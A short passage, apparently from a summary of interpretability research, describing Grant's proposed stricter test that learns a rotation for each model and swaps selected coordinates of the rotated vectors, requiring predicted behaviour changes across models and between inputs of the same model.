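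Grant proposes a stricter test that learns a rotation for each model and swaps only selected coordinates of the rotated vectors. The swap has to change behaviour as predicted in both directions between the models, and between two inputs to the same model. In the example, swapping the second coordinate between two of the donor's own inputs would have no effect, so the test would reject it.
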